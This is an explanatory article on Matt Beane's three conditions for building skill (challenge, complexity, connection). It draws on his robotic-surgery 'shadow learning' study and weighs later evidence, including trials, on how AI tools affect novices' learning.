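# Matt Beane's three C's of skill development: challenge, complexity and connection

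## Matt Beane and the surgery research behind the framework

The researcher Matt Beane argues that people need challenge, complexity and connection in their work if it is to make them skilled. Challenge means working close to one's limits, complexity means engaging with the wider system around a task, and connection means bonds of trust and respect, especially between someone who can do the work and someone learning it. Beane calls these three conditions the skill code. In *The Skill Code*, published by HarperCollins in June 2024, he set them out and argued that most workplaces use robots and AI in ways that weaken all three. The idea grew out of a study of how surgeons learn to operate with robots.

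Beane studies work with robots and AI, largely by watching it where it happens. He earned his doctorate at the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2017, after a two-year break to help found a technology startup, and joined the University of California, Santa Barbara, in July 2018. He is now an associate professor of technology management there and also runs a training company, SkillBench, according to IT Revolution's *Dr. Matt Beane*.

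### Skill and the expert-novice relationship

Beane defines skill as the ability to get results reliably under pressure. A medical student who can describe every step of removing a prostate has knowledge, but still needs skill to do it on a bleeding patient in limited time. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, an excerpt from the book, he grants that courses, books and videos have a place, but only as "table stakes" that let a person start playing. The rest comes from working beside someone better. A novice watches an expert for a while, takes on the easy and safe parts of the job, moves on to riskier parts under guidance, and eventually guides others. Surgeons call this "see one, do one, teach one", and Beane thinks archaeological evidence for something like it goes back about 160,000 years. The arrangement depends on experts having more work than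 they can do alone, so that they need help from novices, who want to help and to learn.

Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, supported the claim that formal training comes second by citing decades of research and a 2011 Accenture survey, in which only one in five workers had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years. The survey is weaker support than it looks, because many of those workers may have had no formal training to learn from, and the figure doesn't show whether the other four in five learned from an expert, worked things out alone, or learned nothing new.

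### The operating-room study

Beane published his two-part study of surgical training as *Shadow Learning* in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2018, with the print version following in March 2019. He first spent two years observing surgeons and residents (doctors training to be surgeons) at five hospitals, comparing robotic operations with traditional open ones. He then ran a blinded interview study at 13 more top-tier teaching hospitals across the United States, interviewing senior surgeons and residents whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average. He needed the average residents for comparison, to identify which habits set the high performers apart.

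Beane later wrote that he had observed 94 operations lasting 478 hours, in an article for IEEE Spectrum that also ran as SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*. His other accounts don't quite match. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) he wrote of close to a thousand hours, and in 2020 he described watching surgeons at 18 hospitals, which is the sum of the five observation sites and the 13 interview sites. The 478-hour figure is better because it comes with a count of operations and postdates the journal paper.

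An open operation usually takes four hands, so the attending (the senior surgeon in charge) needs a resident's help, and the resident learns by giving it. Beane illustrates this with a senior resident he calls Kristen. She makes the first incision for a prostate removal, then leads as she and the attending work with their hands inside the patient.

Six months later Kristen is on a robotic rotation. The robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, has four arms that hold the instruments while a surgeon steers them from a console about 15 feet away. One person can now do almost the whole operation. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says residents were left to hold a tool that cleared smoke and fluid, or to watch from a second console. The attendings had decent reasons for keeping the controls, since a slower operation keeps the patient under anaesthesia longer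 and mistakes cause blood loss. Beane once saw an expert remove potentially cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, saw a resident struggle with the same task for forty.

Beane says Kristen would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure, roughly 6% of the time, and she would spend those minutes on easy work such as cutting through fat. This figure comes from one case he narrates, not an average over his 94 operations. Across the observation sites, he estimated that residents got ten to twenty times less operating time than in open surgery. Kristen had something like 100 minutes of hands-on work in her open operation, so a drop to 15 minutes would be only about sevenfold. A ten- to twentyfold drop would leave her five to ten minutes, and Beane did see turns that short, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well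 in Robotic Surgery*.

Residents got little practice, and the practice they did get was worse. Attendings "helicopter taught", as Beane puts it, calling out corrections for the whole room to hear and taking back control with a tap on a touch screen. Intuitive had introduced a two-console version of the system so that a surgeon could hand control to a trainee, as in a driving-school car, but at Beane's sites it did not noticeably increase the time residents spent operating.

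### Shadow learning

Some residents became good anyway. Beane's guess is that at most one in five at top institutions did. In *AI is No Match for This Ancient Skill-Building Strategy*, his own summary of the book, he describes Beth, a resident at Kristen's hospital with the same attending, similar patients and the same formal training in robotics. The attending let Beth operate for between ten and fifty times as long as Kristen. (Fifty times only works if Kristen sometimes got under five minutes, since the whole operation takes about four hours.)

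Beane called these residents' approach "shadow learning" because they did it largely out of sight and against the norms or policies of their profession. Nobody punished them for it. In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, he treats it as a case of "productive deviance", rule-bending that others tolerate because it gets better results than following the rules. He found three practices, and the successful residents used all of them extensively.

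Premature specialization meant trading a broad medical education for early access to the robot. Residents began in medical school or even before, by joining research projects or finding a mentor who would let them in. Admired Leadership's *The Skill Code* (2024), a summary of the book, quotes an attending who said a first-year resident was already better than most sixth-years. She had spent a year or two in a robot lab, "so it's like cheating, you know?" Specializing early becomes a problem when a robotic operation goes wrong. If the surgeon nicks a vein, the team may have to pull the robot away and open the patient up, which requires the general training that the specialist skipped. Beane says his data strongly suggest that such residents will not be ready for that moment. The forecast is reasonable, but he studied people still in training and could not follow them far enough to check it.

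Abstract rehearsal, which the book calls digital rehearsal, meant practising away from the patient with simulators and recorded operations. One resident told Beane he had watched a single one-hour video perhaps 200 times. Simulator time was hard to get because the software often ran only on the real console and residents had to stay into the evening, when the operating room was empty. Both also left out much of what trainees most needed to see. Surgeons tend to publish operations that went well, and the simulators showed too few of the ways errors pile up and surgeons recover from them.

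Beane's statements about video are in some tension. In 2015 he quoted a chief of urology's remark that "Watching movies does not make you an actor" to explain why residents learned little from the screens in the operating room. UC Santa Barbara's *The Code to Building Skills in Our Modern Workplace* (2024) uses nearly the same line to illustrate the mentors' mistaken scorn for YouTube, and Beane answers that certain ways of reviewing video dramatically improved learning. Both can be true if learning depends on how residents watch. Going through a recording step by step and then using the result at the console is different from staring at a monitor for four hours.

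Under-supervised struggle was the most effective of the three and the most troubling. Some residents worked under star surgeons who were officially running several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated to hospitals or departments that had less experience with the robot. Because they came from an elite programme, they looked like experts there, so the attendings let them operate and even asked for their advice. In the book, Beane stresses that these residents were working near the edge of their ability, sometimes sweating at the console, and that an attending was always available to help. But in his 2020 article he adds that the less experienced attendings were less able to notice when a resident's work was slipping.

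The practices probably reinforced one another. A resident who had spent evenings on the simulator handled the controls smoothly, so the attending handed over more of the operation, which taught the resident things a simulator couldn't. Other residents fell further behind because scarce operating time went to whoever already looked able to use it. Shadow learners also worked in relative isolation, so their discoveries did little to help their peers. Patients bore the risk of the loosely supervised hours. Across the profession, Beane reported that young surgeons were overspecialized and that the supply of experts was shrinking relative to demand.

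### From successful exceptions to three conditions

Beane generally looks for people who succeed where most others fail and asks what they have in common. After the surgery study, he compared findings with researchers studying other occupations, from policing to investment banking, and found similar obstacles and similar ways around them. He also read research from more than a dozen academic disciplines on how people become skilled. He drew the three conditions from all of this work. In the book, he returns to the shadow learners and presents each of their practices as a way of preserving challenge, complexity and connection in a setting that works against all three.

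The original three practices fit the three C's unevenly. Under-supervised struggle is almost purely challenge. Early specialists found mentors, which is connection, but gave up the broad education that complexity seems to require. Residents who rehearsed alone with videos had no expert to connect with, though the rehearsal may have helped them win an attending's trust later. A better example of complexity comes from the 2020 article, in which residents bypassed the attending to question an experienced scrub technician, who sees the patient, the robot and the whole team at once. The framework began with the surgical data, but they fall well short of a test of it.

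The study does show well how robotic training broke down. Beane could compare two ways of training people in the same profession, and he saw that in robotic surgery the expert no longer needed the novice's hands. The comparison also deals with one obvious rival explanation, the cut in residents' working week from 120 hours to 80. That cut had already reduced their practice, but it applied to open and robotic surgery alike.

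The design provides much weaker evidence of how common or how large the problem is. All the robotic operations used the da Vinci, most were urological, and the hospitals were leading teaching centres. Beane chose urology because it had the longest experience with the robot, which makes it useful for studying best practice but a poor guide to surgery as a whole. Residents were also not randomly assigned to shadow learning, so ambitious and gifted residents may have both sought out extra practice and learned faster from whatever practice they got.

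### Robotic training since the study

Beane argued in his thesis that productive deviance is likely to matter most in the first ten to twenty years of a major technical change. If so, training should improve as hospitals catch up with the technology, but the later evidence is mixed.

The most direct measurement comes from the robot, which logs who is moving the instruments. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) used these logs for 59 two-console lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees accounted for 23% of the time the instruments were in use, and junior trainees for 2%. By that measure, a senior trainee did more than half of the operation in only 6 of 42 cases. Their share was highest on a simple ligament (42%) and lowest on the pulmonary artery (14%),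 where a slip is most dangerous. Half of the eight senior trainees were acute care surgery fellows on an elective, which may have lowered the average.

Dutch residents report a situation similar to the one Beane described. In a survey by Zwakman, Trippenzee and colleagues (2025), *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, 86% had never been the first console surgeon, the one mainly in charge of the controls. Some could train on the robot only in the evening or at the weekend. About 19% had first encountered robotic surgery before their residency, for example as researchers, which resembles the early start that Beane's specialists gave themselves. The 86% figure calls for some caution because only 148 of 488 residents replied, a quarter of the respondents worked in hospitals without a robot, and the sample included first-years.

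Other results suggest that residents' exclusion is easing. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, found that residents at a community training programme in Cincinnati did a median of 51–75% of each operation, according to console records. The sample was only 66 cases, which residents chose to report, and 28 were groin hernia repairs. Seniors did nearly all of the 66, and the few juniors got 0–25%. The programme also had a formal robotics curriculum and faculty who expected seniors to operate. Still, the median is far above 6% on the same make of robot, so using the robot evidently doesn't require near-total exclusion.

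Urology has the longest experience with robotic surgery, so training is most likely to have caught up there, but the evidence is mixed. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons, 14% of those in urology said experienced surgeons were not tutoring them adequately, compared with 46% in general surgery. That difference is what one would expect if urology had learned to teach robotic surgery. However, *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology*, a review of the field's training, cites data in which 64% of chief residents said they could not perform a robotic partial kidney removal independently, and 61% lacked confidence in robotic prostate removal, the operation in Kristen's story.

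It is also unclear how much robots contributed to the shortfall. Guo and colleagues cite records from US veterans' hospitals in which residents' independence in general surgery fell by up to 75% over two decades. In thoracic surgery, residents were the primary surgeon in 3.7% of operations in 2004 and 0.5% in 2019. Guo and colleagues suspect that the robot's arrival made this worse, which is plausible, but thoracic residents already had very little independence by 2004.

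In the Ohio State logs, operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, though patients lost slightly more blood. If that held up, attendings would lose less than they fear by handing over the controls. But the comparison covers 59 cases and doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it may only mean that attendings hand over the controls when the operation is easy.

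## What challenge, complexity and connection mean

In a podcast interview with D2L, an education technology company, Beane says he arrived at the three conditions by asking what shadow learners in more than 30 occupations were trying to protect when they bent the rules. He settled on them about two months before he owed his agent a book proposal.

Beane wants each condition to be "healthy". Healthy challenge mostly means the right amount, healthy complexity means the right amount at the right time, and healthy connection means mutual trust and respect.

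### Challenge

Healthy challenge is just short of the limit of a person's ability. The person concentrates hard, makes some mistakes and does worse than she would on an easier task. On the podcast Awesome at Your Job, Beane describes people so absorbed that they can't really hear someone talking to them. This struggle shows people what they can't yet do, which makes them curious and gives them a reason to improve. People stagnate with too little challenge and burn out with too much.

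An expert helps by putting failure in perspective. Beane's example is learning to hit a fastball at major-league speed. A beginner will miss almost every pitch and see even a foul ball as another failure. A coach can set touching the ball as the first goal, so that a foul ball counts as success, and then choose what to work on the next day. Beane thinks novices can take on much more challenge this way than alone. He also thinks many workplaces have become "a bit of a padded playground", because people avoid struggling where colleagues can see them and some policies keep them away from hard work altogether.

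Healthy challenge can be hard to tell from too much challenge. Beane came to see discomfort as a strong sign that a learner is on the right track, according to MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill*. But a learner who is hopelessly out of her depth is also uncomfortable, so whether she can recover from her mistakes is a better sign. Beane's book describes recovery from minor mistakes as a critical part of healthy challenge and also recommends "soak time" to absorb what is new, according to *Deciphering the Skill Code*, a review by the work psychologist Steven Hunt for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.

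Psychologists had said much of this before. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in writings published in English as *Mind in Society* (1978), defined the zone of proximal development as the gap between the problems a child can solve alone and those they can solve with help from an adult or a more capable peer. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With help, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only a nine-year-old's, so testing them alone would miss a large difference in what they are ready to learn. Beane puts the best work just inside a person's limit, whereas Vygotsky's zone starts just outside what the learner can do alone. The two ideas are compatible if the limit is what a novice can manage with an expert nearby, and the fastball example suggests that Beane means this.

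The memory researcher Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make people perform worse during practice but remember more and adapt better afterwards. Examples include spacing out practice sessions and varying the task. In one experiment Bjork cites, children who practised throwing beanbags at a target from two and four feet away later did better at three feet than children who had practised only at three. This supports Beane's claim that people learn while performing below their best, but not every difficulty is useful. A blunt scalpel makes an operation harder without teaching the surgeon much. A trainer can also schedule Bjork's difficulties, whereas working "close to the limit" requires somebody to judge where the limit is.

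Deliberate practice matches Beane's account only in part. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer introduced the idea in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), a study of violinists at a Berlin music academy. Deliberate practice consists of exercises that a teacher designs to improve a particular part of a performance, with feedback and repetition. The two stronger groups of violinists practised alone for about 24 hours a week, compared with about nine for students training to be music teachers. Ericsson and his colleagues distinguished such practice from work, where people have to deliver results and so rely on methods they already trust. Beane wants the struggle to happen inside paid work, where mistakes have consequences. The expert is therefore much more important in his account, because someone has to keep the mistakes small.

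### Complexity

Beane uses "complexity" to mean breadth. He wants people to learn the wider system around their work, including other people's jobs, the tools, and the causes and consequences of the work. The word is a little misleading because it suggests a harder task. Admired Leadership explains it as exposing apprentices to "progressively sophisticated work", which is closer to challenge.

Beane's simplest example of complexity is the clicker a speaker uses to advance slides. Anyone can learn to press the button in a minute. A curious speaker will also find out what the clicker connects to, how the presentation software works and perhaps who ordered the equipment. When the slides freeze, that speaker has some idea where to look. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that people who understand more parts of a job cope better with the unexpected and can move into new areas, which is how careers grow.

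His warehouse research provides a more substantial example. The good managers there knew about things outside their formal duties, such as the seasons of the business, the agencies that supplied temporary staff, and how to shim a rickety taping machine so it didn't shake the packages. They were ready when winter brought a surge of bulky jackets. Beane was observing people who were already good managers, so some of their curiosity may have come with their talent.

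Beane recommends job rotation for gaining such breadth, though he admits that nobody enjoys it. He thinks a leader should acknowledge the annoyance, explain why rotation matters for a career and insist on it anyway. Rotation can presumably fail if trainees leave each department before doing anything difficult, because they won't have learned enough to be of much use there.

Too little complexity leaves people following procedures they don't understand, which the book calls "compliance without understanding". Too much overwhelms them, especially if it arrives as a pile of rules before they have tried anything. On unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 469*, Beane compares this to reading the manual before using a VCR. He would give novices the minimum they need to start, let them try, and return to the concepts once they have run into problems the concepts explain. New-employee orientation usually does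 the reverse, and he thinks people forget most of what it teaches. For dangerous work, the minimum can be very large. Surgical residents, for example, go through medical school before they first help with an operation.

In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Beane says that most research on skill looks at focal tasks, the things people are trying to get good at. That fairly describes beanbag experiments and studies of violin practice, but it leaves out a large body of research on apprenticeship, which is also relevant to connection, his third condition.

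### Connection

In Beane's account, trust and respect between expert and novice give the novice both access and motivation. Novices can't practise until an expert lets them into the room or onto the project, and people work harder to impress someone they admire than to satisfy an abstract wish to be competent. In the book, Beane says challenge and complexity have more to do with the "how" of skill and connection more with the "why".

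He also thinks other people shape which skills a person wants. He draws on *The Smile Factory*, a study of Disneyland by one of his mentors, John Van Maanen. New employees at the park learn to run a cash register and deal with a lost child. By becoming part of the place, they also learn to call customers "guests" and to care about doing so.

The expert also benefits. Beane describes novices as an annoying but necessary disturbance that keeps experts ready for today's problems instead of yesterday's. The bond between them can be short. He suggests that an expert with only six hours to spend with a junior colleague can plan the time so that the colleague can do more alone by the end.

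With too little connection, a capable newcomer may never get a chance at the interesting work. Too much connection could also be a problem if a mentor grows fond of a novice and shields them from failure, which would deprive them of challenge. Experts may also trust people who remind them of themselves, in which case a novice's chance to build skill will depend partly on things unrelated to effort or promise.

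The closest older idea is legitimate peripheral participation, which the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger set out in *Situated Learning* (1991). They argued that newcomers learn by doing real but minor parts of a community's work and gradually become full members. Among the Liberian tailors they describe, apprentices started by finishing garments, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. They moved on to sewing and only later to cutting the cloth, where a mistake is expensive. By then they knew how the pieces had to fit together, which is complexity in Beane's sense. They had also spent a long time among the masters, which is connection.

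Lave and Wenger also describe a case where apprenticeship failed. Some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets worked at wrapping machines from which they couldn't see the skilled butchers cutting meat. Beane's residents at the second console could at least watch. Evidently, employers could separate novices from experts just by where they put the equipment, long before they had robots or AI.

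### How the conditions depend on each other

The three conditions reinforce one another. A novice who handles a hard task well earns an expert's trust, and the expert then hands over something harder. Knowing the surrounding system also helps the novice understand a mistake and so recover from it. An expert who respects a novice is more likely to explain the parts of the job that no one has written down.

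Challenge and complexity can also interfere with each other. A person too absorbed to hear someone speaking can't study the jobs around her. Beane partly addresses this by saying that people should take in the wider system before or after the difficult moment, and definitely not "during the game". That requires some free time between demanding tasks, and a worker who goes straight from one to the next may get plenty of challenge but very little complexity.

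Beane gives the three C's no fixed order because workplaces differ too much in their tools and methods. In *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development* (2025), an interview with the podcast host Ross Dawson, he says the conditions work "in concert, in no particular sequence". The order varies in two of his own stories. In one, a boy named Menelaos is apprenticed to a Greek sculptor. He spends his days fetching lumber, hauling marble and listening to the older boys, and waits years to carve a piece of his own. Connection and complexity come early, and the hardest challenge comes last. (Beane sets this in Athens in 507 BC and says it is all likely true. The signed statue he relies on survives, but art historians place it in Rome, roughly five centuries later.) In the other, the surgical residents who rehearsed with videos struggled alone first and won an attending's trust afterwards.

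He compares the conditions to DNA for the same reason, which is that a few basic ingredients can combine in many ways. Beane refers to the "four amino acids" of genetics, but DNA has four bases, and amino acids are the building blocks of proteins. The comparison also overstates what the framework can do. The order of the bases in DNA carries information that biologists can read. Beane says that the right sequence varies from one occupation to another, but he has no way to determine the sequence that a given occupation needs.

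### The conditions in an ordinary junior job

Beane explains complexity with the example of a factory line worker, whose job can stand for an ordinary junior job. She makes parts for electric vehicles and repeats one task all day. Twenty feet away, her colleagues pack the parts and ship them to dealerships. If she watches how they do it, she will have better ideas for fixing the line when it breaks down, and her next job may be as a line lead.

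His definitions suggest how the other two conditions would apply to her. Once she can do her task without thinking, it no longer challenges her, and she needs something harder, such as working out why a batch of parts keeps failing inspection. Sending her alone to repair a machine in her first week would be too much challenge. Connection would come from an experienced line lead who shows her how to trace the fault, lets her try when the production schedule allows, and doesn't humiliate her if she gets it wrong.

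Going through the job like this is useful because each missing condition needs a different remedy. A mentoring programme won't help her much if the crew is friendly but the work never changes, and harder tasks won't help if the work is already hard and varied but nobody will let her near the machine. The exercise doesn't show whether her employer has any reason to pay for the time.

### The checklists

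The book turns each condition into a ten-point checklist for readers to apply to their own jobs. One item under challenge is having an expert nearby who can help with the frustration of performing below one's best. Beane told Awesome at Your Job that every item describes a specific set of interactions, so a low score also suggests what to change. Readers can use the checklists to compare a job where they learned a lot with one where they are learning little, and managers can use them to check a new way of working before adopting it.

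In the 2025 interview Beane went further and said that the checklists show "very specifically and measurably" whether work builds or degrades skill. Supporting that claim would require evidence that two people scoring the same job roughly agree, and that workers in high-scoring jobs later turn out to be more skilled than similar workers in low-scoring ones. Beane cites no such test when he describes the checklists in either interview. They may still be good prompts for a conversation between a manager and a new hire, even if they are not reliable measures.

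People may not score their own jobs accurately. Bjork's research found that learners often mistake smooth performance for learning, so they may rate a comfortable job too highly. Complexity is also easy to misread, as Admired Leadership's summary shows. Beane asks in the book how one could measure and reward recovery from minor mistakes, which suggests he thought at least one part of healthy challenge had no agreed measure. Hunt replies that psychologists have studied the question extensively and have tested methods for it.

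### Whether each condition is necessary

Beane told the unSILOed Podcast that connection is "strictly required for healthy skill development", but he has been less strict elsewhere. He told Dawson that people can learn without these conditions, which he called idealized. He told Awesome at Your Job that autodidacts get really far alone and that learners need an expert only for "superb progress".

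He can say both because of the word "healthy". But if healthy skill development means development with all three conditions, the strict claim is true by definition, and no self-taught expert could count against it. The more useful claim is that people become skilled faster, or more reliably, when they have all three. That claim could be wrong, and the case for it is different for each condition.

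Of the three C's, challenge has the strongest support. Research on practice gives good reason to think that people stop improving when they only repeat what they can already do.

Whether developing skill requires complexity depends largely on what counts as skill. Hunt quotes the book's definition of skill as the "ability to get results in a complex world", which almost makes complexity a requirement by definition. A warehouse manager needs to know about seasons and suppliers, but a concert pianist can play superbly without knowing how the hall sells its tickets, although she should know something about its acoustics.

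Connection is strictly necessary where other people control the chance to practise. Nobody can teach herself surgery on patients, but a programmer can write code at home and see at once whether it runs. Some people can also practise without needing anyone to impress. The Berlin violinists fall between these cases, since they practised mostly alone but teachers told them what to practise.

Studying people who succeeded, as Beane did, is a sensible way to find conditions that help, but it can't show whether those conditions are necessary. To test whether connection is necessary, a researcher would have to find people who had plenty of challenge and complexity but no connection, and see whether they failed. Such people are hard to find in traditional apprenticeships, which tend to supply all three.

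### What Beane adds, and what reviewers made of it

Little in the separate definitions is new. Hunt says the framework resembles the three Rs (roles, resources and relationships) in his own book *Talent Tectonics*, and that both rest on the same psychological principles of learning. Beane's contribution is mainly to put the conditions together and to notice where they used to come from. Most employers never set out to provide them. Novices got them because experts needed help, so a company can remove all three without meaning to. In an excerpt from his book published by Thinkers50, Beane says that corporations spent more than half a trillion dollars on learning and training in 2022, and that almost none of it went to the bond between expert and novice.

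Hunt recommends the book and praises its explanation of how technology widens the gap between experts and novices. His main complaint is that it offers too few solutions that companies could apply on a large scale, which he attributes to Beane knowing more about robotic automation than about workforce development. He also wanted more on experts whose own skills become obsolete. That criticism applies fairly to the framework too, since a senior worker facing an unfamiliar system may need challenge, complexity and connection as much as a trainee does. Hunt also promotes his own books, but this objection doesn't depend on them.

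A reader posting as bwaber, who says they are a friend of Beane's, also recommends the book and praises its fieldwork. Bwaber agrees with Beane's account of how people build skill but thinks he is too optimistic about technology, and is more pessimistic than he is about large language models.

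## How intelligent technology weakens the three conditions

Beane argues that intelligent technology, as most workplaces use it, weakens all three conditions by removing experts' need for help.

### The novice becomes optional

In *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development*, Beane says workplaces profit from a new tool mainly because it lets the expert "independently" solve more of the problem per hour. A novice who takes part is slower, makes more mistakes and needs attention. Beane's answer to when the expert should hand over the work is "never", because doing so has a downside at any given moment. He calls this the "novice optional" problem.

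Novices can lose out without anyone intending it. On Awesome at Your Job, Beane says organisations and experts will accept even a 5% or 8% gain that leaves novices less involved, partly because experts enjoy using their expertise and having more control. According to IT Revolution's *Expert Discussion with Dr. Matt Beane (Author of The Skill Code)* (2024), he thinks novices often know too little about the work to complain. Whether novices take part then depends on senior people's willpower.

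The benefit is immediate, but the harm appears years later, often at a different organization. In Beane's account of robotic surgery, hospitals hired new surgeons who had the legal right to use the robot but lacked the competence or confidence. These hospitals, rather than the teaching hospitals that had saved time earlier, then paid for remedial training under names such as "proctoring", which took senior people away from their usual work for six to nine months.

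Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives a more general economic explanation for why firms let this happen. Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because workers can take them to a competitor. Firms still trained junior employees because their work covered the cost. An analyst at Goldman Sachs, for example, built spreadsheets that the bank needed and learned the business along the way. If software builds the spreadsheets, someone has to pay for the training separately.

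Many people worry that AI will eliminate entry-level jobs, and a Brookings article warns that employers who stop offering them will cut off the path to senior expertise. Beane argues that the juniors whom firms still hire also learn less, which he considers a worse problem. Kristen, the surgical resident, learned less even though she had a job and was in the operating room for the whole procedure. Counting junior vacancies wouldn't reveal this problem, because a firm could have it while hiring as many graduates as ever.

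### The cases outside surgery

Chip design shows how juniors can lose challenge. Over about ten years, software has taken over much of the work of arranging a chip's components. Junior engineers used to do calculations that fed into a senior engineer's layout, and Beane says many now get only isolated pieces of analysis. He adds that some custom chips still need manual work, so the loss varies by project.

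With AI, junior software developers can finish a task too easily while finding it too hard to understand. Gene Kim, who hosted the IT Revolution talk, described a trial of a coding assistant with about 50 people. Junior developers wrote much more code, but senior reviewers found errors that made it unfit for use. Beane thinks juniors in this position can't see the kinds of mistakes they make, so they can't practise recovering from them.

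Beane's banking example is mainly about complexity. In an excerpt from the book, he says senior bankers now get market analysis and company valuations directly from tools such as FactSet and CapIQ, while juniors spend most of their time on rote reports, away from the seniors. One senior banker complained that juniors understood "what's going on with the business" less well. Police recruits have a similar problem when they fill in the paperwork for a crime-prediction system while their mentors are out in the community.

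Law firms illustrate the loss of connection. When AI reviews the documents in a case, a partner has less reason to involve a junior lawyer, who then sees less of the partner's daily work. Document review was probably never very educational in itself, but it gave the junior a reason to be around the partner. The same can happen in software. Beane told Korte (2026), in *The cost of moving fast*, that a senior developer can now do two weeks of work in two hours without reaching out to a junior.

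These cases make the mechanism plausible outside surgery. But Beane's accounts describe changes in who does what, and don't measure what juniors could do before and after.

### Thirty occupations and a trillion dollars

After the surgery study, Beane examined 31 other settings, according to IT Revolution. He did some of the fieldwork himself and reanalysed data that other ethnographers had collected, according to the podcast Peoples & Things. The affected occupations he lists include radiology, journalism, long-haul trucking and call centres. He says the same bonds are breaking "almost every time".

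This is decent evidence that the pattern occurs outside surgery, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because ethnographers don't choose workplaces at random and "almost every time" isn't a count. The list even includes bomb disposal, which Beane elsewhere presents as an exception because a robot there brought expert and novice together.

Beane has also suggested that 2.7 billion working adults may be losing their main path to expertise. He starts from research that estimated language models could speed up at least a modest share of the work done by about 80% of workers. But that research covered American jobs, and it didn't examine whether novices used to learn from those tasks.

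The dollar figure is another extrapolation. Beane cites estimates that the skills gap, meaning skills employers need and can't find, costs global manufacturing a trillion dollars, then writes "Multiply that by every industry" and arrives at a "multitrillion-dollar problem". By 2025 he was calling it a trillion-dollar problem and describing his arithmetic as "all estimation of course". The problem could well be large, but his calculation doesn't isolate the share of the gap that technology causes by cutting novices out. Employers can't find skilled people for many other reasons, including retirements and low pay.

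### A randomized trial of AI and learning

The most direct experimental evidence on challenge comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once.

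After a ten-minute warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand (p = 0.01). The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the hand-coding group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding and explaining errors. People coding by hand ran into more errors, and Anthropic's summary suggests that they learned by resolving them, which is close to what Beane means by healthy challenge.

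Shen and Tamkin also used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
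| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions made many errors but fixed them on their own, and they did about as well as those without AI. The four who had the AI fix their errors scored lowest and took longest. This suggests that AI does the most harm when it solves the problems people would otherwise struggle with. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better engineers may have asked better questions, and the 86% score is the average of only two people.

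In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects that the trial used GPT-4o, an old model even then. He also notes that half the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. Without them, the AI users were 25% faster. He argues that people who learn less from each task might still learn more overall by doing more tasks.

The trial's averages allow a rough check. AI users scored about three-quarters as high as the others, so they would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to make up the difference. They took 23 minutes instead of 25, so they would complete only about 9% more. If Goedecke's 25% means a quarter less time, his faster group would learn about as much as the others, but he gets that group by dropping half the participants afterwards, which undoes the randomization. Quiz scores are also a crude measure of learning.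 Newer agents save much more time, but someone who hands them the whole job may learn almost nothing from it.

sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* raises another problem, which is that the quiz came straight after the task and so tested short-term recall. The post also points out that participants with one to three years of Python experience saved a lot of time without a significant drop in their scores. With so few people in that subgroup, a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

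Neither group had an expert at hand, so the trial doesn't test connection or show whether human help would have been better. A senior engineer who simply dictated the answers might have harmed learning just as much.

A much larger study is consistent with the trial's split between ways of using AI, though it can't establish cause. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, and linked them to in-person competitions that ban AI. Yao argues that the competitions' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI and still differ in skill, so an employer would find the loss hard to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes applying existing skills, which is visible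 in usage data, from forming new ones, which is hard to detect there. The paper does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Whom engineers ask for help

Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff provides evidence on connection. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many now took questions to Claude before asking a colleague, and one estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but added that juniors now get better answers and "learn faster".

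Beane told Korte that, according to this report, "people aren't going to each other anymore". That overstates the finding, since about half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. Keen users were also overrepresented in the sample, and employees were answering their employer's questions about its own product without anonymity. Those biases probably inflated the praise, which makes the complaints about lost contact more believable. Nearly a year later, an Anthropic engineering leader told Fortune (2026) that working mostly with agents had started to feel lonely on the Claude Code team.

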